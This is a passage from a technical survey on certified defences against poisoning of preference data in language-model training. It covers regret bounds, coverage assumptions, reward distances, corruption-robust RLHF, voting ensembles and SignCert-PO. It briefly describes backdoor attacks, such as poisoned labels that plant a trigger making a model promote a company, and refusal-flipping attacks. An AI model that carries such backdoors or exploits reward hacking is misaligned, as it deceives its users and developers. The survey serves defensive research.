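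$$\begin{aligned}
J_r(\pi^*) &\le J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)+\varepsilon\\
&\le J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\\
&\le J_r(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line holds because no policy does better than $\hat\pi$ on $\hat r$, and the other two lines replace one reward with the other. The regret, meaning how much of the clean objective the developer loses by training on the poisoned reward, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. The proof also works for neural networks, provided that each policy is the best for its own reward within the same set. If training stops early and $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy on $\hat r$ by $\delta$, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon+\delta$.

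When training reaches the closed-form optimum, the regret equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. At $\varepsilon=\beta=0.1$, this second bound is 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the first.

A policy's behaviour can change much more than its value. In the closed-form optimum, moving the rewards by up to $\varepsilon$ can raise an answer's weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ by a factor of $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$ and shrink the divisor $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The answer's probability can therefore change by a factor of up to $\exp(2\varepsilon/\beta)$. This factor is 7.4 when $\varepsilon=\beta=0.1$ and about 485 million when $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$. In the second case, an answer that the clean policy gives once in a billion attempts could make up a third of the poisoned policy's answers, even though the regret is at most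 1.

For example, suppose a chatbot can recommend either of two equally good products, and the reference policy recommends each half the time. An attacker who sells one of them raises its reward by 0.1 and lowers the other's by the same amount. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy now recommends the attacker's product 88% of the time, which brings the attacker extra sales. The guarantee on value still holds. The average clean reward hasn't changed, because the products are equally good, and the regret of 0.03 comes entirely from the KL penalty.

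A guarantee on value does limit behaviour that scores very low under the clean reward. Suppose clean training would bring the objective to within 0.1 of the highest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and every harmful answer scores at least 10 points below the maximum. The poisoned policy's average clean reward is then within 0.3 of the maximum, so at most 3% of its answers can be harmful. If harmful answers scored only 0.3 points below the maximum, the same bound would allow every answer to be harmful.

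Finding a small $\varepsilon$ that holds for every answer is hard. The certified interval around a median score can be narrow on familiar answers and several points wide on unfamiliar ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject uniform error limits for a similar reason: in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the training reward differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. A developer could impose a limit by clipping all scores to between 0 and 1, but the resulting regret bound of 2 would be useless.

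The intervals become more useful if the developer trains on their lower ends. Call the lower end $\ell$ and the width of the interval $w$, and let $\hat\pi$ now be the best policy for $\ell$. The clean score is never below $\ell$ and never above $\ell+w$, so for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_\ell(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_\ell(\pi)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$$

The trained policy is therefore worse than $\pi$ by at most the average width of the intervals on $\pi$'s own answers. If $\pi$ is the reference policy, the developer can sample its answers and measure those widths. Wide intervals on strange answers no longer weaken the guarantee, because training already uses the lowest reward in each interval. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the general principle as pessimism in the face of uncertainty. The drawback is that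 the policy also avoids unfamiliar answers that are good.

### A small average error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on test data, which guarantees very little about the optimal policy. Suppose all true rewards are 0 and the reward model is right about every answer except one, which it scores 10 points too high. If the reference policy gives that answer once in a million attempts, the mistake adds only 0.00001 to the average error, and a test set of 10,000 sampled answers has a 1% chance of containing the answer. At $\beta=0.5$, the answer's weight in the optimal policy is $10^{-6}\times e^{20}=485$, compared with 1 for all other answers combined, so the optimal policy gives this answer 99.8% of the time.

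The policy loses no true reward here, because every answer is worth 0. But suppose the overrated answer has a true reward of −1 and the reward model scores it 9. The error is still 10 points and the policy still produces that answer 98.5% of the time, but the average true reward now falls from almost 0 to −0.985. A short training run might never sample such a rare answer, but the protection would then come from stopping early rather than from the small average error.

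Theorists exclude such cases by assuming coverage, meaning that the data represent the answers that a policy gives. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

It is 1 for the reference policy and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then relates the error on the new policy's answers to the error on the reference policy's answers:

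$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r-r|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r-r)^2}$$

In the example where all true rewards are 0, the optimal policy has a coefficient of about 996,000. Multiplying its square root, 998, by the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, 0.01, gives a bound of 9.98, which equals the actual average error on the new policy's answers. If the coefficient were at most 100, the error could be at most 0.1, because no such policy gives the overrated answer more than 1% of the time. The coverage assumption excludes the bad policy from the guarantee, but training can still produce such a policy.

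The KL penalty is often too weak to keep the policy within the covered range. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards range from 0 to $R$, the penalty allows an answer's probability to grow by a factor of about $\exp(R/\beta)$. Adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which increases with $C^\pi$, lowers the limit to about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=10$ and $\beta=0.5$, these limits are 485 million and 21. In the example, the added penalty would keep the overrated answer's probability at about 18 in a million. It would also restrict good answers. A correct solution that the reference policy produces once in a thousand attempts could reach a probability of only about 2%.

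Huang and colleagues prove that, when labels are honest, their version of DPO, which includes this penalty, competes with every policy that the data cover well. Ordinary DPO needs the data to cover every policy it might choose. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is again 485 million for $R=10$, so the bound is informative only for small reward ranges or enormous datasets. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also finds an inherent weakness in the KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are comparatively likely.

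A high correlation between the learned reward and the true one is another kind of average guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up worse than the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much improvement such a correlation guarantees. For single answers, with each reward measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, their bound is

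$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C^\pi-1-g^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $g$ is the gain in the learned reward. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and the learned reward is normally distributed. At $\beta=1$, the KL-penalised optimum gains 1 standard deviation on the learned reward and at least 0.53 on the true one. At $\beta=0.5$, the learned reward rises by 2, but the bound allows the true reward to fall by 1.27. The reward model is the same in both cases, and only the policy has moved further. The theorem says nothing about a policy that gives answers the reference policy never gives.

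### Distances that track regret

A distance between two rewards is useful only if it reflects which policies they favour. Plain distance doesn't, as the earlier example of a tiny reward and its negative showed, and the $2\varepsilon$ bound has the same weakness. If all rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, reversing their signs changes each by at most 0.1. The bound then allows a regret of up to 0.2, twice the largest possible loss of reward, so it gives no protection against a complete reversal.

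Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes potential shaping and then measures correlation. Suppose each reward has an optimal policy without a KL penalty. Using the second reward's policy in place of the first's loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $\|R_1\|_2$ is the overall size of the first reward and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. $K$ is a coverage constant. The developer computes the correlation over a chosen distribution of steps, and neither optimal policy may take any step more than $K$ times as often as that distribution contains it. With the reference policy as the distribution, the one-in-a-million answer makes $K$ at least a million.

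STARC, the later distance from Skalse and colleagues, has three steps. It puts each reward into a standard form, so that rewards differing only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's outcomes become identical. It then divides each by its size and measures the distance $d$ between the results. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's average return under the true reward $R_1$ and the learned reward $R_2$. If the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

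$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller positive constant $L$: some pair of policies that meets this condition loses at least that much. A small STARC distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound can be large even when all policies earn almost the same true reward. If poisoning produces a large STARC distance, some switch that the poisoned reward favours would be costly, but training might not make that switch.

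STARC detects errors that an average hides. Suppose that, among a very large number of possible answers, one has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0, and corruption adds 10 to the reward of a different answer. The STARC distance, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, is about 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the corrupted answer. But because the distance counts every possible answer, nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a sample from the reference policy would probably miss a corrupted answer that the policy rarely gives.

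Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 situations and 4 actions. When both used the same measures of size and distance, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.86 and EPIC's was 0.78. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers had to estimate STARC by sampling. The estimate was 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance was zero and 1.71 for a reward and its negative. The estimates ranked the pairs in the expected order, but they couldn't have proved that a distance was small.

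STARC ignores the scale of the reward, but scale affects the optimal policy when a language model is trained with a KL penalty. Two rewards with a STARC distance of zero can therefore still produce very different policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* takes another approach to imperfect rewards, deriving a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

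### Learning a policy from corrupted comparisons

The bounds so far take a wrong reward as given. Another line of work starts from the corrupted comparisons and bounds how much true reward the final policy loses. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to inspect a fixed dataset and change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it, including the answers as well as the labels. (In the rest of this section, $\varepsilon$ is this share.)

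The method first fits a reward model while leaving out the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that the model fits worst. It alternates between choosing which comparisons to leave out and refitting the model until the fit stops improving. When the data don't cover every direction in the feature space, it collects all reward models that fit the data almost as well and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across this set. That policy is pessimistic in the same sense as one trained on the lower ends of certified intervals.

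The first step resembles the filter that Wang and colleagues tried against their attack on answer length, but that filter made harmful answers more common. Leaving out the comparisons that the reward model fits worst is provably safe only if the remaining data still determine the reward well enough, so each version of the theorem includes a coverage assumption. The table shows how each bound grows and how many comparisons its proof requires when 1% are corrupt, each answer is a single step, and the reward model has 30 features, as in Bose and colleagues' HelpSteer experiment. These counts set unknown constants to 1 and omit logarithmic terms.

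| Coverage assumption | Growth of the bound | Effect of reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% | Comparisons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data vary in every direction of the feature space | Almost $\varepsilon$ | About 41 times smaller | At least 300,000 |
| The data vary wherever the target policy's answers do | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 3.2 times smaller | 24 trillion |
| As above, and the target policy's average features lie in well-covered directions | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 10 times smaller | 8 billion |

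The best growth rate requires an assumption that limits how much corruption the theorem can handle. For single answers, feature vectors have length at most 1, so the squared distance between two of them is at most 4. If this variation is spread evenly over $d$ directions, each direction has at most $4/d$. The theorem requires the variation in each direction to be at least five times the corrupted share, so the share can't exceed $0.8/d$. That limit is 2.7% for 30 features and 0.02% for 4,096.

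The weaker assumptions avoid that limit but give looser bounds. With 30 features and 1% corruption, the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound has a main term of $30^{3/2}\times 0.1\approx 16$ if its other factors are 1, which is more than the 11 that any policy in this setting can lose. The hidden constants could change the comparison, but the bound would still grow with the number of features. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

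*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several agents, each with its own reward and preference labels. The extended method seeks a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The bound limits the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing alone. The method fits each agent's reward with the same trimming step, computes optimistic and pessimistic values, and picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap.

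If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the gap grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share. If they cover only an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the gap grows with the square root of that share. Covering the equilibrium alone isn't enough, because the learner also needs data on what each agent could gain by deviating. The bounds also grow in proportion to the number of agents. Nobody has proved whether weaker coverage makes the square root unavoidable. Finding the best joint policy takes too much computation, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster method for a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices. The gap for this method also grows with the square root of the corrupted share, plus an error that shrinks with more computation.

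Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, come closer to ordinary language-model training. They keep the KL penalty and don't require a linear reward. Their variant of DPO gives each comparison a noise term $\xi_i$, which shifts the gap in reward that the label reflects, and penalises these terms so that most are zero. With $N$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, the regret is at most

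$$\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\|\xi^*\|_1+5\log\frac{M}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $G$ measures coverage, $M$ measures the variety of possible reward models, and $\|\xi^*\|_1$ is the total size of the true noise terms. If an attacker shifts a fixed share of the comparisons by a fixed amount, this total grows with $N$, so more data doesn't remove the corruption's part of the bound. Shifting 1% of comparisons by 5 points each gives a bound above 2.5, even with $G=1$ and $R=1$. That is more than twice the whole range of the reward.

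The proof also assumes that the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Huang and colleagues argue that this kind of condition does not hold for large language models. They prove that without it, a closely related method that adds the same kind of pessimistic term to DPO can lose its guarantee. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 7.6%, compared with 6.3% for ordinary DPO. They used a public preference dataset without adding corruption, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to poisoning.

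If a learner collects comparisons during training, its regret can have a bound that grows linearly with the number of false labels. Ni and Lai (2026) prove such a bound in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* for linear rewards, with one comparison per round and at most $C$ flipped labels over $K$ rounds. Their learner focuses on the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The flips add a term proportional to $C/\alpha$ to the bound on total regret, so the added regret per round is proportional to the share of labels flipped. Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes makes this term 20 times larger than it would be for an ordinary average. The main term of the bound contains no coverage coefficient, because the learner can seek out the data it lacks.

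### Which assumptions a developer could check

Text generation makes some of these assumptions easier to meet. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the learner already knows how each action changes the situation, as Ni and Lai require. A developer can also treat a whole answer as one action, which removes the factors that grow with the number of steps. The developer can check that the randomness is fixed by running part of the training twice and comparing the weights.

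Linearity is harder to establish. If a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final layer, the learned reward is linear in the model's features by construction. But the theorems also require people's true preferences to be linear in those features. Tests on trusted comparisons could only disprove this, by revealing systematic errors. Nika and colleagues say they chose linear rewards partly because they knew of no suitable corruption-robust methods for more general ones.

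Coverage is partly measurable because a language model gives an exact probability for any answer it samples. The developer can estimate $C^\pi$ by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the ratio of each answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. This estimate is unreliable because the sample can miss the few very large ratios that may dominate the true average. The KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower bound, because $C^\pi$ is always at least $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 has a coefficient of at least 22,000, so to guarantee an average error below 0.1 on its answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound would need a root-mean-square error below 0.0007 on the reference policy's answers. The developer can check only the policies it has, but many of the theorems need coverage of the best policy for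 the true reward, which nobody can sample.

With pessimistic training, the developer can avoid the coverage assumption by settling for a guarantee about the clean reward model's scores. Averaging the certified lower bounds on the scores of the finished policy's answers gives a lower bound on the policy's average clean score, apart from sampling error. This holds even if training didn't reach the optimum. The guarantee doesn't correct mistakes that the reward model would have made with clean data.

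Even this floor depends on a limit on the number of corrupted comparisons, and the developer can't determine that number from the data alone. A limit on corrupted annotators is easier to justify than one on corrupted labels, but the developer still needs evidence about who the annotators are and whether one person controls several accounts.

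## Guarantees computed for the policy itself

A developer can certify the policy's decisions directly, without calculating how reward scores affect its behaviour. Researchers have proved such guarantees for game-playing policies and for small language models that vote on each word. A related method checks every training update instead. For language models trained on preferences, the voting guarantees so far cover at most nine corrupted examples, while the poisoning experiments used from 90 to more than 16,000.

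### A single action and a whole game

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded games without playing any itself. Each record, called a trajectory, lists the situations, actions and rewards of one game. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first practical poisoning certificates for this kind of training. It applies partition and vote to the trajectories, so that, for example, 50 policies vote on every move.

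COPA's simpler guarantee is that the vote in a given situation picks the same action under every permitted attack. This can matter on its own, for instance if the action is braking for a pedestrian. The other guarantee is a lower bound on the total reward of a game, which certificates for single actions don't provide. If they cover 399 of 400 moves, poisoning may still change the remaining one. The game then continues through situations that the clean policy never reached, where nobody has checked the votes.

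COPA therefore follows every path that an attacker could cause. Suppose the 50 policies cast 30 votes for "up", 15 for "stay" and 5 for "down". An attacker needs to change eight votes to make "stay" win, by 23 to 22, and 13 to make "down" win, by 18 to 17. If the attacker can change at most ten votes, the search must follow "up" and "stay" but can ignore "down". COPA repeats this check in each new situation and reports the lowest total reward of any path.

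The number of paths can double with each uncertain move, so 20 such moves can lead to about a million paths. The search also needs a game without randomness. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the growth of the search limited COPA to 400 of the 2,000 steps in a full game of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and 75 of the 600 steps in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. Within those steps, the highest total reward that COPA could certify was 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

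COPA can also pool the votes from the last few moves, which gives a larger majority if the best action rarely changes. Pooling strengthened the certificates in Freeway, but voting on each move separately often worked better in Breakout and a driving simulation, where the best action changes more often.

### Noise in place of a search

The multi-level defence from Liu, Cullen and colleagues replaces the search with differential privacy, adding noise while the policy trains. If a game's total reward always lies between 0 and $b$, then

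$$J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\delta\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward after training on clean data and $J(\tilde\pi)$ is the average after poisoning. The number $\varepsilon$ grows with the attacker's budget and shrinks with the noise, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for unlikely failures. At $\varepsilon=0.69$, the floor is about half the clean reward. The formula needs no list of possible paths, so it also works for full-length games, random environments and continuous actions such as the movements of a robot's joints.

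In Freeway, the newer defence guarantees at least half the clean reward with 7.17% of the trajectories corrupted, and the paper gives COPA's figure as 0.008%. Comparing the two percentages is misleading because COPA's must come from a much larger dataset. The newer defence's dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them, but 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one.

The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison because both methods were tested in the same setting. With noise chosen to give about the same average reward as COPA, the newer method certified actions in Freeway against 58.7 corrupted trajectories on average, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout the figures were 7.6 and 6.6. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes under COPA, a removal and an addition, but as one under the newer method.

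The noise makes the policy worse even without an attack. At the level used in this comparison, it lowered the average reward from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway and from 385 to 321 in Breakout. With a different learning algorithm and the most noise, the Breakout score fell from 389 to 103.

Liu and colleagues also attacked a simulated running robot whose policy averaged 87.0 after training with noise. The more damaging of their two attacks reversed the rewards in some trajectories.

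| Trajectories corrupted | Certified floor | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 61.0 |

The floor applies to the average over both the noise in training and the games, so a developer who trains one policy and releases it has no guarantee that its own average over games stays above the floor.

For a language model, the strength of the guarantee would depend on which quantity the developer bounded. Suppose the clean model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, $\varepsilon=0.69$ (so $e^{\varepsilon}\approx 2$) and $\delta$ is negligible. If every harmless answer earns a reward of 1, the lower bound, which divides the clean model's expected reward by $e^{\varepsilon}$, guarantees only that about half of the answers are harmless. The same theory also gives an upper bound, which multiplies by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Applied to the rate of harmful answers,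 it limits them to 0.2%.

### Voting on every word

To apply partition and vote to text, Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts and used DPO to train a copy of the same base model on each. The 20 copies write an answer by voting on the next token, adding the winner to the text and voting again. Every copy must wait for each vote, because a certificate for the fifth token holds only if the first four haven't changed. The smallest certified radius among the tokens applies to the whole passage.

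The paper defines two guarantees. Stability means that no permitted attack can change any token of the passage. Validity means that no permitted attack can make the policy produce a particular harmful text. For example, changing the start of some cleaning advice from "You should" to "To clean" breaks stability but does no harm, whereas advice to mix bleach with ammonia would be harmful however the answer began.

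The table shows the stability results for different numbers of corrupted examples. The percentages are the share of prompts whose first token is certified, and the lengths are the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer.

| Model and voting rule | First token, 1 example | 5 examples | 9 examples | Length, 1 example | 5 examples | 9 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
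| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

Twenty votes can certify at most nine changes. The run-off rule does better because it uses more information from each copy. The two tokens with the most votes go to a second round, where every copy votes for one of them, including copies that first voted for another token.

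Even with the run-off, the certificates cover only the first few words, because copies trained on different comparisons soon phrase their answers differently, and a split vote is easy to change. Ghitu and Wicker measure the first token separately because many attacks on finished models work by changing the start of a refusal from "Sorry" to "Sure". A certified first token guarantees less when it is a word like "I", which can begin both a refusal and a harmful answer.

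### Ruling out a harmful text

Validity is easier to certify than stability because an attacker must gather votes for one particular token. The same calculation ruled out "down" in the game example. Ghitu and Wicker call their algorithm the first to certify against targeted attacks, but COPA's search had already used this calculation for actions in games.

They gave the copies the beginnings of harmful answers from the preference data and tested whether an attacker could force the next token. For OLMo-1B, they report that an attacker with five corrupted examples could not force the harmful first token on 99.1% of prompts. With nine, the share of protected prompts fell to 54.8%, and the certified length fell from 19.3 tokens to 9.2.

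The printed formula overstates some of these radii. It gives the number of votes the harmful token would end up with and doesn't subtract the votes it already had. If 14 copies vote for a safe token and 6 for the harmful one, the formula gives a radius of 10, although five changed votes would make the harmful token win 11 to 9. If the researchers' code follows the formula, the validity results are too high wherever some copies already voted for the harmful token.

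The collective certificates, which consider 100 prompts together, have a larger problem. They are meant to be stronger because the attacker must use the same corrupted examples for every prompt. For Gemma2-2B with nine corrupted examples, they raise the share of certified first tokens from 26.2% to 95.5%. But a corrupted copy can vote for the harmful token on all 100 prompts. On 34% of the prompts, seven well-chosen copies could be enough. Nine copies chosen at random would succeed on most of these, so the collective figure should be closer to 70%.

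An error in the printed optimisation problem could explain the difference. The printed problem allows the attacker to use only copies that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the accompanying proof, those are the copies an attacker cannot use. The plain stability results are more reliable because they don't depend on either formula.

Even a correct validity certificate would cover only the exact wording on the list. An attacker who can't make the policy produce "mix bleach with ammonia" might get it to produce "combine ammonia and bleach". However, taking the smallest radius in a phrase is more cautious than necessary, because blocking any one token blocks the whole phrase.

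The copies can also vote on five tokens at a time, which cuts the computation needed to check validity to about a fifth. The certificates then became stronger later in the answer, because the copies tended to settle on stock refusals or harmless text. Ghitu and Wicker report that this effect grows as each copy gets less data. A strong certificate can therefore come from copies that have learned to give much the same response to every prompt.

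### An attack on the voting models

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a PoisonBench attack that corrupted about 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic whenever a trigger appeared. They compared 20 voting copies with a single model trained on all the data, measuring how much more often each mentioned the target than a clean model did.

Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. Success ranged from 1.3% to 48.9% for the single models and from 0% to 5.7% for the voting copies. Both of the highest rates were for OLMo-1B with Tesla as the target.

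The certificates can't explain this result, because the attack corrupted far more than nine examples. If the corrupted comparisons are spread evenly, each of the 20 parts is about 10% poisoned, so no copy was trained only on clean data. Each copy received only 250 updates, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may have trained too briefly to learn the backdoor. Testing one copy on its own would show how much of the protection came from the vote.

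### Five hundred models choosing a tool

The largest certified budget for a language model comes from a different kind of training. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of choosing among 150 software tools into 500 sets of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each set. The copies then vote on which tool to use. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to switch the result to another valid tool, which is about the most that 500 votes can certify.

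The voting model chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate covers wrong choices as well as right ones, since it guarantees only that the attacker can't change the vote. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163 examples.

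These copies learned from demonstrations rather than preferences. Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that fine-tuning on demonstrations is substantially more secure than DPO. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuning test used 25 times as many copies, and those copies chose one answer from a short list while the DPO models wrote free text.

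### Checking the direction of each update

SignCert-PO, developed by Ono and colleagues, uses a single policy and a single reward model. It calculates how much the reward model would have to change before an answer's advantage changed sign.

The last layer of a reward model usually computes a weighted sum of features, $w^{\top}h$, plus a constant. Let $h_j$ be the features of answer $j$ and $\bar h$ the average features of the answers in its group. Moving the weights by a distance $\tau$ can change the advantage $A_j$ by at most $\tau\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The sign is therefore safe up to the radius

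$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the answer's radius and $\epsilon$ is the size of change the developer wants to allow for. For example, two answers with advantages of 1 and 2, whose features lie at distances of 2 and 1 from the average, have radii of 0.5 and 2. At $\epsilon=0.8$, the second advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.2, but the first goes from 1 to −0.6, so training makes that answer less likely.

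For most certificates, the developer fixes the budget and checks which decisions stay the same within it. SignCert-PO instead resets the budget, $\epsilon$, for every batch so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below it. Training reverses the updates for those answers.

Ono and colleagues tested the method with honest preference data and a gold reward model as the judge. The table shows how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer. The ordinary method is a variant of GRPO. The third column of results gives the best of three other methods for preventing reward hacking.

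| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO variant | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
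| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though two or three of those leads are within the variation between runs. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, it did clearly worse than one rival method and slightly worse than the ordinary method. SignCert-PO adds almost no computation to the ordinary method, and a training step with Pythia 1B took about 7.5 seconds with either.

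The largest gain, from 21% to 60%, depends on when training stops. The ordinary policy peaked at 55.8% and then declined, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and stayed near that level, so the two methods' best policies were much closer than their final ones. The stability is still useful, because a developer without a gold reward model wouldn't know when to stop. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which such a developer couldn't do.

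Much of the benefit comes from giving less weight to answers with small advantages. A simpler version that weighted answers only by the size of their advantage, without using the features, reached 54.3%.

The method still needs a KL penalty. At $\beta=0.001$, the true reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and the ordinary method. When Ono and colleagues trained the reward model for Pythia 1B on 2.3 million comparisons, the ordinary policy won 64.1% of the time and SignCert-PO won 43.0% to 56.1%, depending on its settings. They attribute the poor results to overfitting of the reward model, but the ordinary method scored higher with this amount of data than with any other.

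### Why the radius does not count poisoned labels

Poisoning could defeat SignCert-PO without making any radius small, because the method measures each radius from the developer's reward model, which may already be poisoned. Consistent false labels can give a harmful answer a large advantage and therefore a large radius. SignCert-PO would then give the attacker's preference more weight than an honest preference between two closely scored answers.

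To turn a radius into a number of labels, a developer needs a limit on how far each false label can move the weights. Yang and colleagues prove such a limit for log-linear DPO, equal to the largest possible error in the gradient divided by the curvature of the loss. The same reasoning works for a reward model whose features are frozen and have length at most 1. If an attacker flips 100 of 100,000 labels, the bound on the movement of the last layer, under the most favourable assumptions about the data, is 0.06 with 30 features and 4.1 with 2,048, the number in the Pythia 1B reward model. An advantage with a radius of 2 would therefore be guaranteed with 30 features but not with 2,048.

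Ono and colleagues trained the whole reward model in their experiments, so the features weren't frozen. They prove that the last-layer radius is never smaller than the corresponding estimate for all the parameters, so it can overstate how safe a sign is. The radius still ranks the answers fairly well. When they randomly perturbed all the parameters, it had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same.

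Yang and colleagues also carry their limit through to the policy. If $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the policy's weights after clean and poisoned training, then for every prompt $x$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot|x)\big)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2$$

With the same 100 flips and $\beta=0.1$, the bound on the KL divergence is 0.18 for 30 features, so the probability of any set of answers can change by at most 30 percentage points. For 2,048 features the bound is 840, which allows almost any change in behaviour.

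### Why certified signs do not determine the final policy

Even if poisoning left the sign of every advantage unchanged, it could still change the policy a great deal. An advantage of 2 has the same sign as one of 0.1 but moves the policy 20 times as fast. Two training runs that agree on every sign in the first step can therefore have different policies, and sample different answers, in the second step.

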